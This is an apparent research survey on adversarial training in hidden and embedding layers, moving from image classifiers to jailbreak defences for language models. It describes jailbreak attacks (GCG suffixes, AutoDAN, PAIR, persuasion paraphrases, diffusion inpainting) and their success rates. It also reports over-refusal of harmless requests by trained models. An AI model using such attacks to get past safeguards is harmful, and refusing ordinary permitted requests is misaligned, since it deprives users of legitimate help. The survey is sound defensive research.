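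The researchers found a possible explanation for the difference in a small two-layer network. They computed the singular values of its Jacobian, which measure how strongly the activations respond to input changes in different directions. Training on input perturbations reduced the response in every direction. Training on hidden perturbations mostly reduced responses that were already weak. This preserved useful information but left the network sensitive in the directions where a small input change moves the activations most.

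### Robust inputs and fragile hidden layers

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, began with networks that had already undergone PGD adversarial training on inputs. They cut each network at a hidden layer $i$ and attacked the activations there with PGD. To choose the radius, they measured how far an input attack moves the activations:

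$$\epsilon_i\;\propto\;\operatorname{mean}_x\,\lVert h_i(x)-h_i(x^{\text{adv}})\rVert_\infty.$$

The networks were less accurate under these attacks on hidden activations than under input attacks. Accuracy generally fell as the attacked layer got deeper, then recovered somewhat in the last few layers.

Some of this fragility probably comes from the shape of the perturbation set. Like the box in the example with two principal components, the $\ell_\infty$ ball lets every activation move by the full amount at once, which an input attack generally cannot do. The hidden attack therefore searches many activations that an input attack can't reach, and we can't tell how much of its success depends on them. The ball also isn't a covering set, because its size is based on an average shift and some inputs will shift the activations by more than that.

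Kumari and colleagues argue that protecting hidden layers helps because it makes the head less sensitive. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the constants of its parts, so a less sensitive head lowers this bound. They estimated local constants near test images and found that adversarial training had reduced the constant of the whole network but had not consistently reduced those of the heads. This supports their argument only weakly, because the bound is loose, the head's constant depends on the scale of the activations, and they estimated the constants by adding noise to images and activations, which can miss the most sensitive direction.

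Their remedy was to fine-tune the network on both kinds of perturbation, using the loss

$$\omega\,L\big(g(h(x+\delta)),y\big)+(1-\omega)\,L\big(g(h(x)+\eta),y\big),$$

where PGD finds $\delta$ and $\eta$ separately. On CIFAR-10 the best $\omega$ was 0.2, which gives the hidden attack four times the weight of the input attack. Fine-tuning lasted between one and five passes through the training data. The table shows accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack on the input, with a limit of 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 8/255 for the others. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into nine.

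| Dataset | Fine-tuning on input attacks only | With random noise in a hidden layer | With attacks on a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% |

Hidden attacks raised accuracy under attack by about 4 to 7 percentage points on the four colour datasets. Random noise added at most 1.3 points, so the gain depends on choosing harmful directions. The quality of the hidden attack also mattered, since accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 reached only 48.8% with a one-step hidden attack in place of PGD. Accuracy on unaltered images rose by half a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet. Kumari and colleagues report the best layer for each dataset, which may slightly overstate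 the benefit. But choosing one of four layers at random at each step worked about equally well on CIFAR-10, with 53.5% accuracy under attack.

They also developed a latent attack, which uses hidden layers to construct harmful images. It finds a harmful activation perturbation, then looks for an allowed image change that reproduces it as closely as possible, and repeats the two steps. On MNIST, the attack was slightly stronger than PGD, reducing accuracy to 90.78% rather than 92.52%. On CIFAR-10, the two were about equal. The attack worked best through the first or second layer, but training on CIFAR-10 worked best at the eleventh.

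PGD may have missed failures in these networks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which counts an image as a failure if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one, called Square Attack, uses no gradients. The paper tested 49 published networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one of them, and for eight the accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower.

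Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost much less accuracy, falling from 53.04% to 49.12%. Mądry and colleagues' network fell from 47.04% to 44.04% in the same comparison, so the lead of Kumari and colleagues' network shrank from six points to about five. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 58.20% accuracy on its own, well above what the gradient attacks left. If the defence had worked only by making gradients useless, we would expect Square Attack to do relatively better.

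But training on input perturbations alone can produce similar gains. Without hidden perturbations, a network trained by Engstrom and others reached 49.25% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one trained by Rice and others reached 53.42%. Differences in design and training make this comparison rough. It doesn't contradict Kumari and colleagues' controlled experiment, but it does show that hidden perturbations were not necessary for accuracy at that level.

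### One step at several layers

One-step training is faster than PGD training but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks, sometimes within one pass through the data. Park and Lee (2021) tried to prevent this by perturbing hidden layers along with the input in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*.

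Their method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), runs the unaltered image forwards and backwards once. This yields the loss gradient at the input and at every hidden layer. At each layer $k$ in a chosen set $K$, with $h_0=x$ as the input, the perturbation is

$$\delta_k=\eta_k\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k}L\big).$$

A second forward pass adds all these perturbations, and training reduces the resulting loss.

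For small perturbations we can work out what this does. Let $J_k$ be the Jacobian from layer $k$ to the last hidden layer. The perturbation that accumulates there is about

$$\hat\delta\approx\sum_{k\in K}J_k\,\delta_k.$$

If $v$ is the loss gradient at the last hidden layer, the chain rule makes $J_k^\top v$ the loss gradient at layer $k$. The increase in loss is then

$$v\cdot\hat\delta\;\approx\;\sum_{k\in K}(J_k^\top v)\cdot\delta_k\;=\;\sum_{k\in K}\eta_k\,\lVert\nabla_{h_k}L\rVert_1.$$

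To first order, SLAT is ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at each chosen layer. Park and Lee argue that the penalty also makes the loss closer to linear inside the perturbation ball, so a single gradient step finds a perturbation close to the worst case. Their derivation approximates the loss's curvature by a product of gradients, which may not be accurate. However, they measured smaller gradients at the perturbed layers of SLAT networks and a nearly linear loss along the attack direction, which is consistent with their conclusion.

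One-step training on inputs already includes the $k=0$ penalty, yet it still collapses. That penalty can miss a large hidden gradient at one image, because the encoder's Jacobian can suppress it and leave the input gradient small there. Penalising both gradients makes this mismatch less likely.

The table compares methods of training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10. The PGD test used 50 steps and ten restarts, and both attacks allowed changes of up to 8/255.

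| Training | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, input only | 87.42% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 100.5 |
| One step from a random start, input only | 90.76% | 3.90% | 0.44% | 99.7 |
| SLAT | 85.91% | 47.06% | 44.62% | 104.6 |
| One step with a penalty on misaligned gradients | 82.88% | 48.90% | 46.22% | 297.9 |
| PGD with 7 steps, input only | 84.86% | 51.63% | 48.65% | 383.2 |

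Adding hidden perturbations raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 44.62% and increased training time by about 4%. The first and third rows differ only in the hidden perturbations, so this is strong evidence that activation perturbations can protect against input perturbations. But PGD training on the input alone was 4 points more accurate, though it took 3.7 times as long. It was also ahead by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet. SLAT therefore saves computation but protects less well than training with a good input attack.

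Whether SLAT works can depend on which layers it perturbs. The version in the table perturbs the input and the first two of the network's four groups of layers. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.00% with the last two groups instead of the first two, and 43.58% with all four. Perturbing the deeper groups may have failed to prevent the collapse because a penalty on the gradient at a deep layer does not limit how much earlier layers amplify an input change. Kumari and colleagues got good results from perturbing a deep layer, but their networks had already been trained to withstand PGD on the input, and that training continued.

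### Input attacks that use hidden layers

Hidden layers can also help to find harmful inputs. The LAFEAT attack changes only pixels, but it chooses the changes using features from hidden layers as well as the network's output. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks from Clustering Effect Perspective*, ran it on ResNet-18 networks from four versions of adversarial training. Accuracy was 1.0 to 4.2 points lower under LAFEAT than under AutoAttack. The extra errors come from pixel changes within the usual 8/255 ball, so even accuracy under AutoAttack can overstate worst-case robustness.

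To see what the attack does inside the network, Jin and colleagues averaged each class's activations at each layer, then measured how often a test image's activations were closest to the average for its own class. For unaltered images, this share rises with depth and ends up close to classification accuracy. It also ends up close to accuracy under PGD. Compared with PGD, LAFEAT leaves more images with activations closest to the correct class's average, yet it causes more misclassifications. On average, LAFEAT also moved the last convolutional layer's activations a shorter distance than PGD did.

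The distance that activations move is thus a poor measure of harm. A radius based on the shifts that PGD causes may well be large enough to include the shifts that LAFEAT causes, but training on activation perturbations within that radius would help only if the attack used in training found the same directions as LAFEAT.

Jin and colleagues did not train on activation perturbations. Their defence, sufficient adversarial training (SAT), perturbs the image to maximise

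$$L\big(g(h(x+\delta)),y\big)-\frac{\Lambda}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\lVert h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\rVert_2,$$

where the sum covers $n$ layers and $\Lambda$ is a random weight. Larger values of $\Lambda$ favour image changes that cause errors while barely moving the activations. SAT also trains the network to keep each class's activations close to their average.

On ResNet-18, SAT raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 38.02% to 42.52% and under LAFEAT from 37.05% to 43.08%, compared with PGD training. On a Wide ResNet, accuracy rose by two points under LAFEAT but didn't improve under AutoAttack (44.24% with PGD training and 44.10% with SAT). The gain was also small when SAT was combined with TRADES, a common variant of adversarial training on inputs, and a million generated training images. Accuracy rose from 63.46% to 63.56% under AutoAttack and from 62.88% to 64.17% under LAFEAT. A network's true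 robustness can't exceed the lower of its two accuracies, which rose by only 0.7 points in this case, from 62.88% to 63.56%. Part of the improvement under LAFEAT may therefore come from SAT making failures harder for this attack to find.

### Measuring image changes by their effect on activations

Activations can serve another purpose in adversarial training: deciding which image changes to allow. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used them this way to protect networks from several kinds of image change at once. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) solves

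$$\max_{\tilde x}\;L\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\lVert\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\le\epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $\phi(x)$ collects normalised activations from many layers of a network. At each position in a layer, the normalisation scales the vector of activations to length 1. The layer's size determines a further scaling factor. The resulting distance is called LPIPS. The network that measures it can be the classifier itself or a separate one with fixed weights.

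The attack searches over images, so every activation it tries is one that an actual image produces. The normalisation also prevents training from weakening the attack by enlarging a layer's activations, which was a problem for Goodfellow and colleagues. But the search is harder. For a small image change $\delta$, the constraint is about $\lVert J\delta\rVert_2\le\eta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $\phi$. This is an ellipsoid in pixel space that is longest in the directions that change the activations least. The best first-order step is proportional to $(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla_xL$, which Laidlaw and colleagues can only approximate. For training, they use a search that needs less computation and adds a penalty when the activations move too far.

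They checked the LPIPS distance by showing online workers about 2,800 pairs of images and asking whether the images in each pair looked the same. Across attack types and strengths, the average LPIPS distance, computed from AlexNet activations, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Changes that people notice equally often can have very different $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norms, but their LPIPS distances are similar. A single limit on LPIPS can therefore include many kinds of change without allowing very visible ones.

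The table gives results for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. Spatial attacks shift parts of the image slightly, and JPEG attacks alter its compressed form. "All five" is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly under every attack in the five columns before it. PAT was not trained on any of these attacks. In these results, it used the classifier's own activations to measure distance.

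| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ perturbations | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| $\ell_2$ perturbations | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

PAT protects more evenly across attack types than a specialised defence, but does worse against the attack that defence targets. On CIFAR-10, where this loss is larger, PAT reached 30.2% accuracy under the $\ell_\infty$ version of AutoAttack, compared with 49.0% for $\ell_\infty$ training. Its accuracy across all the attack types was 21.9%, compared with 1.0% for $\ell_\infty$ training. The $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ results come from AutoAttack, but the other columns come from single attacks, so stronger versions of those attacks might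 lower the accuracies.

PAT also fails against the strongest attack of the kind it trains against. Laidlaw and colleagues' full perceptual attack reduced the most resistant network to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. Training on approximate perceptual attacks thus improved resistance to other image changes but left the networks highly vulnerable to stronger perceptual attacks.

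### What later defences perturb

Later input-trained networks have scored well above Kumari and colleagues' method and SLAT. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences using AutoAttack. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* reproduces three of its CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255: 71.1% for a 2023 network by Peng and others, 70.7% for a 2023 network by Wang and others, and 66.1% for a 2021 network by Gowal and others. The list contains nothing newer than 2023, so the current record may be higher, and the list doesn't show whether any leading defence of 2025 or 2026 uses activation perturbations.

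Wang and others applied TRADES to inputs and added many images from a diffusion model. Their result was more than 20 points higher than the 49.12% of Kumari and colleagues' network, but the extra data and larger network could explain much of the gap. A fair test would keep the data, network and input attack the same and add only worst-case activation perturbations. Kumari and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2019 and found a clear benefit, but their baseline was only about 46% under PGD, which left far more room to improve than Wang and others' network does.

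## Does training on embedding perturbations protect language models against prompts?

Training on embedding perturbations protects language models well against adversarial suffixes but less reliably against reworded requests, and it makes them refuse harmless requests more often. The perturbed embeddings generally match no text, so the protection cannot come from training on the prompts an attacker might send. One theory is that the protection is a side effect of making the model less sensitive in general. Researchers have developed several newer methods to make protection against reworded requests more reliable.

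### How continuous adversarial training works

Xhonneux and colleagues proposed two algorithms, continuous adversarial training (CAT) and continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO). Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a refusal $y$, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The embedding attack described earlier takes ten steps to find a perturbation within $\ell_2$ balls that makes $\hat y$ more likely. Training then adjusts the weights to make $y$ more likely and $\hat y$ less likely under this perturbation.

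The radius $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues report a fraction of 0.05 for Mistral and Llama-2, 0.075 for Zephyr, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3, although their list of settings has 0.3 for Gemma and Phi-3 under CAT.

Apart from weights on the terms, CAT minimises

$$-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\eta)\;+\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\eta)\;-\;\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u),$$

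where $x+\eta$ stands for the perturbed embeddings, and $x_u$ and $y_u$ are an ordinary request and a helpful answer. The second term can fall without limit as the harmful reply's probability approaches zero. In early experiments it tended to dominate, and models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to the first two terms, and they train on seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

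CAPO needs no ordinary examples. It minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\eta)}{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\eta)}-\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,$$

where $p_0$ is the original model. With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is zero when the odds of a refusal against the harmful reply, under attack, are $e^2\approx7.4$ times the original model's odds without an attack. Going beyond this target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from drifting towards refusing everything.

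The 299-fold saving in computation mentioned earlier is for CAPO. By the same count, R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, needs about 708 times as many passes through the model as CAT. CAT's saving in GPU time appears to be smaller, at roughly tenfold. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 hours on eight GPUs for R2D2 and under 7 hours on two GPUs of the same type for CAT.

### Attack success before and after training

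Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the trained models with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The GCG attack adds an optimised suffix to the request, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model repeatedly rewrite the request based on the target's replies. The last column of the table shows how many of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", the model answered. MT-Bench scores the quality of answers out of 10.

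| Model and training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
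| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 42.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 6.04 | 95% |

CAT reduced GCG's success rate to between 5% and 17.5% on all five models, even though training never used a suffix. The perturbations were essential. Training with the CAPO loss but without perturbations changed GCG's success rate by only one request in 40, lowering it on Gemma and raising it on Phi-3. Training with a one-step attack instead of a ten-step one lowered the rate on Gemma by 62.5 points.

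PAIR remained effective against some models, succeeding on 77.5% of requests for Mistral and on 40% for Phi-3 with CAT, the same as before training. The measurements are also imprecise, since an attack that fails on all 40 requests could still have a true success rate of about 7%. Results for PAIR also differ greatly between studies. In the table, PAIR succeeds on 10% of requests for Zephyr trained with CAT and 60% for the R2D2 model, although the text of the same paper gives 40% for R2D2. When Dékány and colleagues tested published versions of both, PAIR succeeded on 42.5% of requests for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. They used a slightly different set of requests, and a different attack set-up may explain the rest of the discrepancy.

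The training also protects only against small perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on $\eta$, the embedding attack broke every model they had trained.

### Refusing harmless requests

Knowledge benchmarks can hide excessive refusal. Researchers usually run multiple-choice tests such as MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, but use it in safety tests. Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template. The original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217, and the R2D2 model refused 308.

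Most HarmBench requests are commands, and the trained models, including R2D2, often refused a command, whether harmful or harmless, but answered the same request when it began with "Could you please". Still, the protection generally held against polite phrasing. Polite versions of the harmful requests succeeded on 52.5% of attempts against the original Zephyr and on none against the CAT version.

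The results were worse on a larger test, XSTest, which includes 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. According to Dékány and colleagues, CAT reduced the share of these requests that the models answered from 98.8% to 50.8% for Zephyr and from 98.8% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-32B. Part of CAT's protection may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse anything that looks dangerous.

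### What the ball contains

The ball around a prompt's embeddings contains only sequences with the same number of vectors as the prompt. Adding a GCG suffix makes the prompt longer, which puts it outside the ball at any radius. PAIR usually changes the length too. Besides the original prompt, the ball can contain only prompts that replace some tokens with others whose embeddings lie within $\varepsilon$ of the originals.

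Such swaps are unlikely at the radii that CAT uses. If two token embeddings have average length, one lies within 0.1 of that length from the other only when the angle between them is less than 6 degrees, a cosine above 0.995. The cosine must exceed 0.998 at a radius of 0.05, and 0.95 at a radius of 0.3. Perpendicular embeddings of average length are 1.41 average lengths apart, which is 14 times a radius of 0.1. Most balls therefore probably contain only one token, but we can't rule out exceptions, because a large vocabulary may include a few near-duplicates and Xhonneux and colleagues do not report distances between tokens.

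This also explains why an adversarial embedding often stops working when we convert it back to text. The usual method replaces each perturbed vector with the nearest token embedding. If every other token is more than $2\varepsilon$ from the original, every point in the ball is closest to the original, so the conversion returns the original prompt. Mishra and colleagues saw a similar result with steered states. With a larger radius, the nearest tokens may differ from the original ones, but the conversion still moves each vector away from the point the attack found.

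Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, argue that an input change can always reproduce the effect of a change to the embedding weights, and that fragile weights therefore help to explain jailbreaks. If each token is represented as a vector with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, multiplying that vector by the embedding matrix $W$ gives the token's embedding. If the columns of $W$ span the embedding space, any perturbation $\eta$ of the embedding equals $W\delta$ for some change $\delta$ to the input vector. But $\delta$ assigns a real number, possibly negative, to every token in the vocabulary. Nobody can type such a mixture of tokens, so the argument does not show that a jailbreak exists.

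Training a model with CAT to withstand attacks that no user can carry out also makes it resist many attacks that users can. The training attacks don't include the users' attacks, so coverage can't explain this resistance.

### An explanation from in-context learning

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, propose an explanation that doesn't require the ball to contain any real prompt. They study a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each prompt contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ from a linear regression problem, with $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, followed by a query $x_q$. The weights $w$ differ between prompts, so the model has to infer them from the examples (in-context learning). The model is a single attention layer without the usual softmax, preceded by an embedding matrix $W$ that turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$.

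During training, an adversary adds a perturbation of length at most $\varepsilon$ to each embedded example. During testing, the adversary instead changes the inputs themselves, moving each of the last $M$ examples by at most $r$. This second attack stands in for a jailbreak suffix. The training loss has no convenient formula, so Fu and Wang replace it with an upper bound and solve for the model that minimises the bound. If the embedding space has no more dimensions than the input, the resulting worst-case error is at most

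$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+Mr^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. The training radius $\varepsilon$ appears only in the denominator, so the bound on the error from input perturbations falls as the embedding radius grows.

The mechanism is easiest to see when each input is a single number with variance 1. If the embedding multiplies it by $\sigma$ and there are many examples, the trained model predicts

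$$\hat y_q=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}\;\hat w\,x_q,$$

where $\hat w$ is the slope it estimates from the examples. Training on perturbations shrinks every prediction towards zero, much as ridge regression does. At $\varepsilon=\sigma$ it halves them. An adversary who distorts the examples then has less influence on the answer, even if the distortion is much larger than anything in the training ball.

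Shrinking also makes the model less accurate when there is no attack, and the bound does not show which effect is larger. Suppose the adversary can change the estimated slope by a fraction $a$ of its true value, and let $s=\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2)$. The worst-case error is then the correct answer times

$$(1-s)+sa=1-s(1-a).$$

A larger radius reduces $s$, which lowers this error only if $a>1$, when the attack is strong enough to reverse the sign of the slope. Against weaker attacks, a larger radius increases the worst-case error in this one-dimensional example, even though the upper bound falls. With more dimensions, reducing $s$ starts to help at a lower attack strength.

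Because of the fourth powers in the bound, the theorem also predicts a noticeable benefit only when the radius is comparable to the smallest singular value. If that value is 1, a radius of 0.05 reduces the first term of the bound by less than 0.001%, whereas a radius of 1 halves it.

The idealised model also differs greatly from a chatbot. Fu and Wang point out that looking up a token's embedding is the same as multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, as their model does. But their adversary can change inputs by arbitrarily small amounts, while replacing one token with another always moves the one-hot vector by $\sqrt2$, however similar the tokens are. Their adversary also changes existing examples and cannot lengthen the prompt, and their model has to predict a number, not decide whether to refuse. The theory shows how training on embedding perturbations can help against input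 attacks that those perturbations don't cover, but it doesn't establish that this happens in CAT.

### Evidence from the embedding matrix

The bound is smallest when none of the singular values is very large or very small. Fu and Wang therefore created ER-CAT, which adds to CAT a penalty on the spread of the embedding matrix's singular values. They tested six models on 100 harmful requests with six attacks, four of which add suffixes, and tried each jailbreak prompt five times. The table shows the average success rate over the six attacks, calculated from their results. The win rate is the share of answers to ordinary requests that a judge model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model, after correcting for length.

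| Model | Attack success: original / CAT / ER-CAT | Win rate: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% / 7.6% / 10.9% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% / 4.9% / 5.8% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% / 12.4% / 5.7% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% / 2.1% / 2.5% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% / 12.5% / 9.0% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% |
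| Gemma-2B | 21.7% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 64.0% / 41.8% / 40.4% |

CAT again made every model much harder to attack, but it also made the models' answers considerably worse. ER-CAT, which adds the penalty, is safer than CAT on Llama-2 and Qwen, with slightly worse answers. On Vicuna and Mistral it gives much better answers but is slightly less safe. On Llama-3.1 it is worse than CAT in both safety and answer quality.

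These differences are weak evidence for the theory, because ER-CAT also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. Less weight on refusing harmful requests could by itself explain the better answers. When Fu and Wang varied the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models, they found no consistent trend. They suspect that their optimiser, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the difference in strength.

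These comparisons also do not test the theory's main prediction, because the radius was always 0.05. Xhonneux and colleagues varied the radius on Gemma, but their accounts of the results conflict. They write in the main text that larger radii gave more robustness and less utility. In the appendix, they report that as the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, the loss under GCG fell from 14.9 to nearly zero, which would mean less robustness, while the MMLU score rose from 0 to about 0.39.

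### Balls around real jailbreaks

Dékány and colleagues attribute CAT's weakness against reworded requests to the fact that it perturbs only the plain harmful request. No small perturbation of that request resembles a persuasive paraphrase. Their method, MixAT, first rewrites the request with one of 40 persuasion strategies and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text. The region of allowed perturbations therefore includes at least one real jailbreak, the rewritten request itself. Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones.

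They tested seven kinds of attack, including unmodified requests. The table first gives the share of requests for which at least one of the seven succeeded, then the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered.

| Model | Original | CAT | Paraphrases without perturbations | MixAT | MixAT with some GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% / 98.8% | 70% / 50.8% | 77.5% / 94.0% | 15% / 74.0% | 7.5% / 56.4% |
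| Llama3-8B | 90% / 98.0% | 82.5% / 48.4% | 70% / 84.4% | 25% / 40.0% | 15% / 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% / 99.2% | 92.5% / 52.4% | 85% / 71.6% | 15% / 40.4% | 5% / 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% / 98.8% | 82.5% / 42.0% | 100% / 92.0% | 7.5% / 47.2% | not tested |

CAT alone left models vulnerable to at least one attack on most requests. On Qwen2.5-32B, GCG succeeded on 12.5% of requests after CAT, but PAIR succeeded on 65%. Training on paraphrases alone had the opposite weakness. On Zephyr, the paraphrasing attack succeeded on 2.5% of requests, but GCG succeeded on 55%. Training on embedding perturbations therefore seems to help mainly against suffix attacks such as GCG, while training on real paraphrases seems to help mainly against attacks that reword the request.

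Training on both perturbations and paraphrases produced most of the gain, and combining them in the same example added somewhat less. When Dékány and colleagues alternated between perturbed plain requests and unperturbed paraphrases, the rate was 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama3, compared with 15% and 25% for MixAT, which combines the two. With 40 test requests, the differences are three and five requests.

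The attacks also have to adapt to the model as it trains. Generating all the training attacks in advance on the original Llama3 raised the share of broken requests from 25% to 52.5%. MixAT took about as much GPU time as CAT or less, because it needed fewer training steps. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training mix raised the estimated cost of training Zephyr from about \$11 to \$80. After MixAT training, Llama3 and both Qwen models left more than half of the harmless XSTest requests unanswered.

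### A wider range of prompts

A model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama3-8B with an attack called inpainting. Because a diffusion language model can fill in any missing part of a text, the attack uses one to write a request that would naturally come before a given harmful reply. Inpainting succeeded on 77% of requests against a model trained with MixAT and GCG suffixes.

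Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but use too few kinds of prompt. Their distributional adversarial training (DAT) uses inpainting to write 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour and keeps the 16 that best elicit harmful replies. It then perturbs their embeddings, as CAT does. They set the perturbation radius to infinity, so only the number of gradient steps limits the attack. The perturbation set therefore contains every prompt of the same length, but a search with a limited number of steps explores only a small part of it.

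The table shows their results for Llama3-8B on 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N tries many random alterations of a request. "Any attack" also counts repeated attempts with the unmodified request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
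| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The last two rows test embedding perturbations fairly directly. Adding these perturbations to the diffusion prompts reduced Best-of-N's success rate from 88% to zero and GCG's from 20% to 8%, but inpainting's success rate rose from 23% to 32%.

DAT's lead over CAT on Llama3 comes almost entirely from inpainting, the same method that produced DAT's training prompts. On GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, the two differ by at most 5 points. DAT has therefore fixed a weakness that Hu and colleagues knew about, and it remains unclear how it would do against natural prompts from an unfamiliar source. The results for Qwen2.5-14B are more encouraging, because DAT also did better than CAT against PAIR (0% compared with 14%) and Best-of-N (2% compared with 11%). The rate at which at least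 one attack succeeded was 18% for DAT and 93% for CAT.

Both the number and the choice of prompts mattered. On Llama3, inpainting's success rate fell from 54% to 22% as Hu and colleagues increased the number of diffusion prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16. When they trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, inpainting succeeded on 61% of requests rather than 22%, while the model answered harmless requests at a similar rate. They also prove that the worst-case loss averaged over the diffusion model's prompts is close to the average over natural prompts if the two distributions are close. They do not measure how close the distributions are, and keeping only 16 of 1,000 prompts changes the distribution to which the theorem applies.

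### More weight on the hardest examples

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) change how training combines the losses, but keep the same prompts and perturbation ball. CAT averages the loss over all harmful examples, so a few examples on which the model still fails may have little influence. Their method, WARDEN, minimises the largest average loss that any reweighting of the examples could produce while keeping the weights close to uniform. It keeps them close by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

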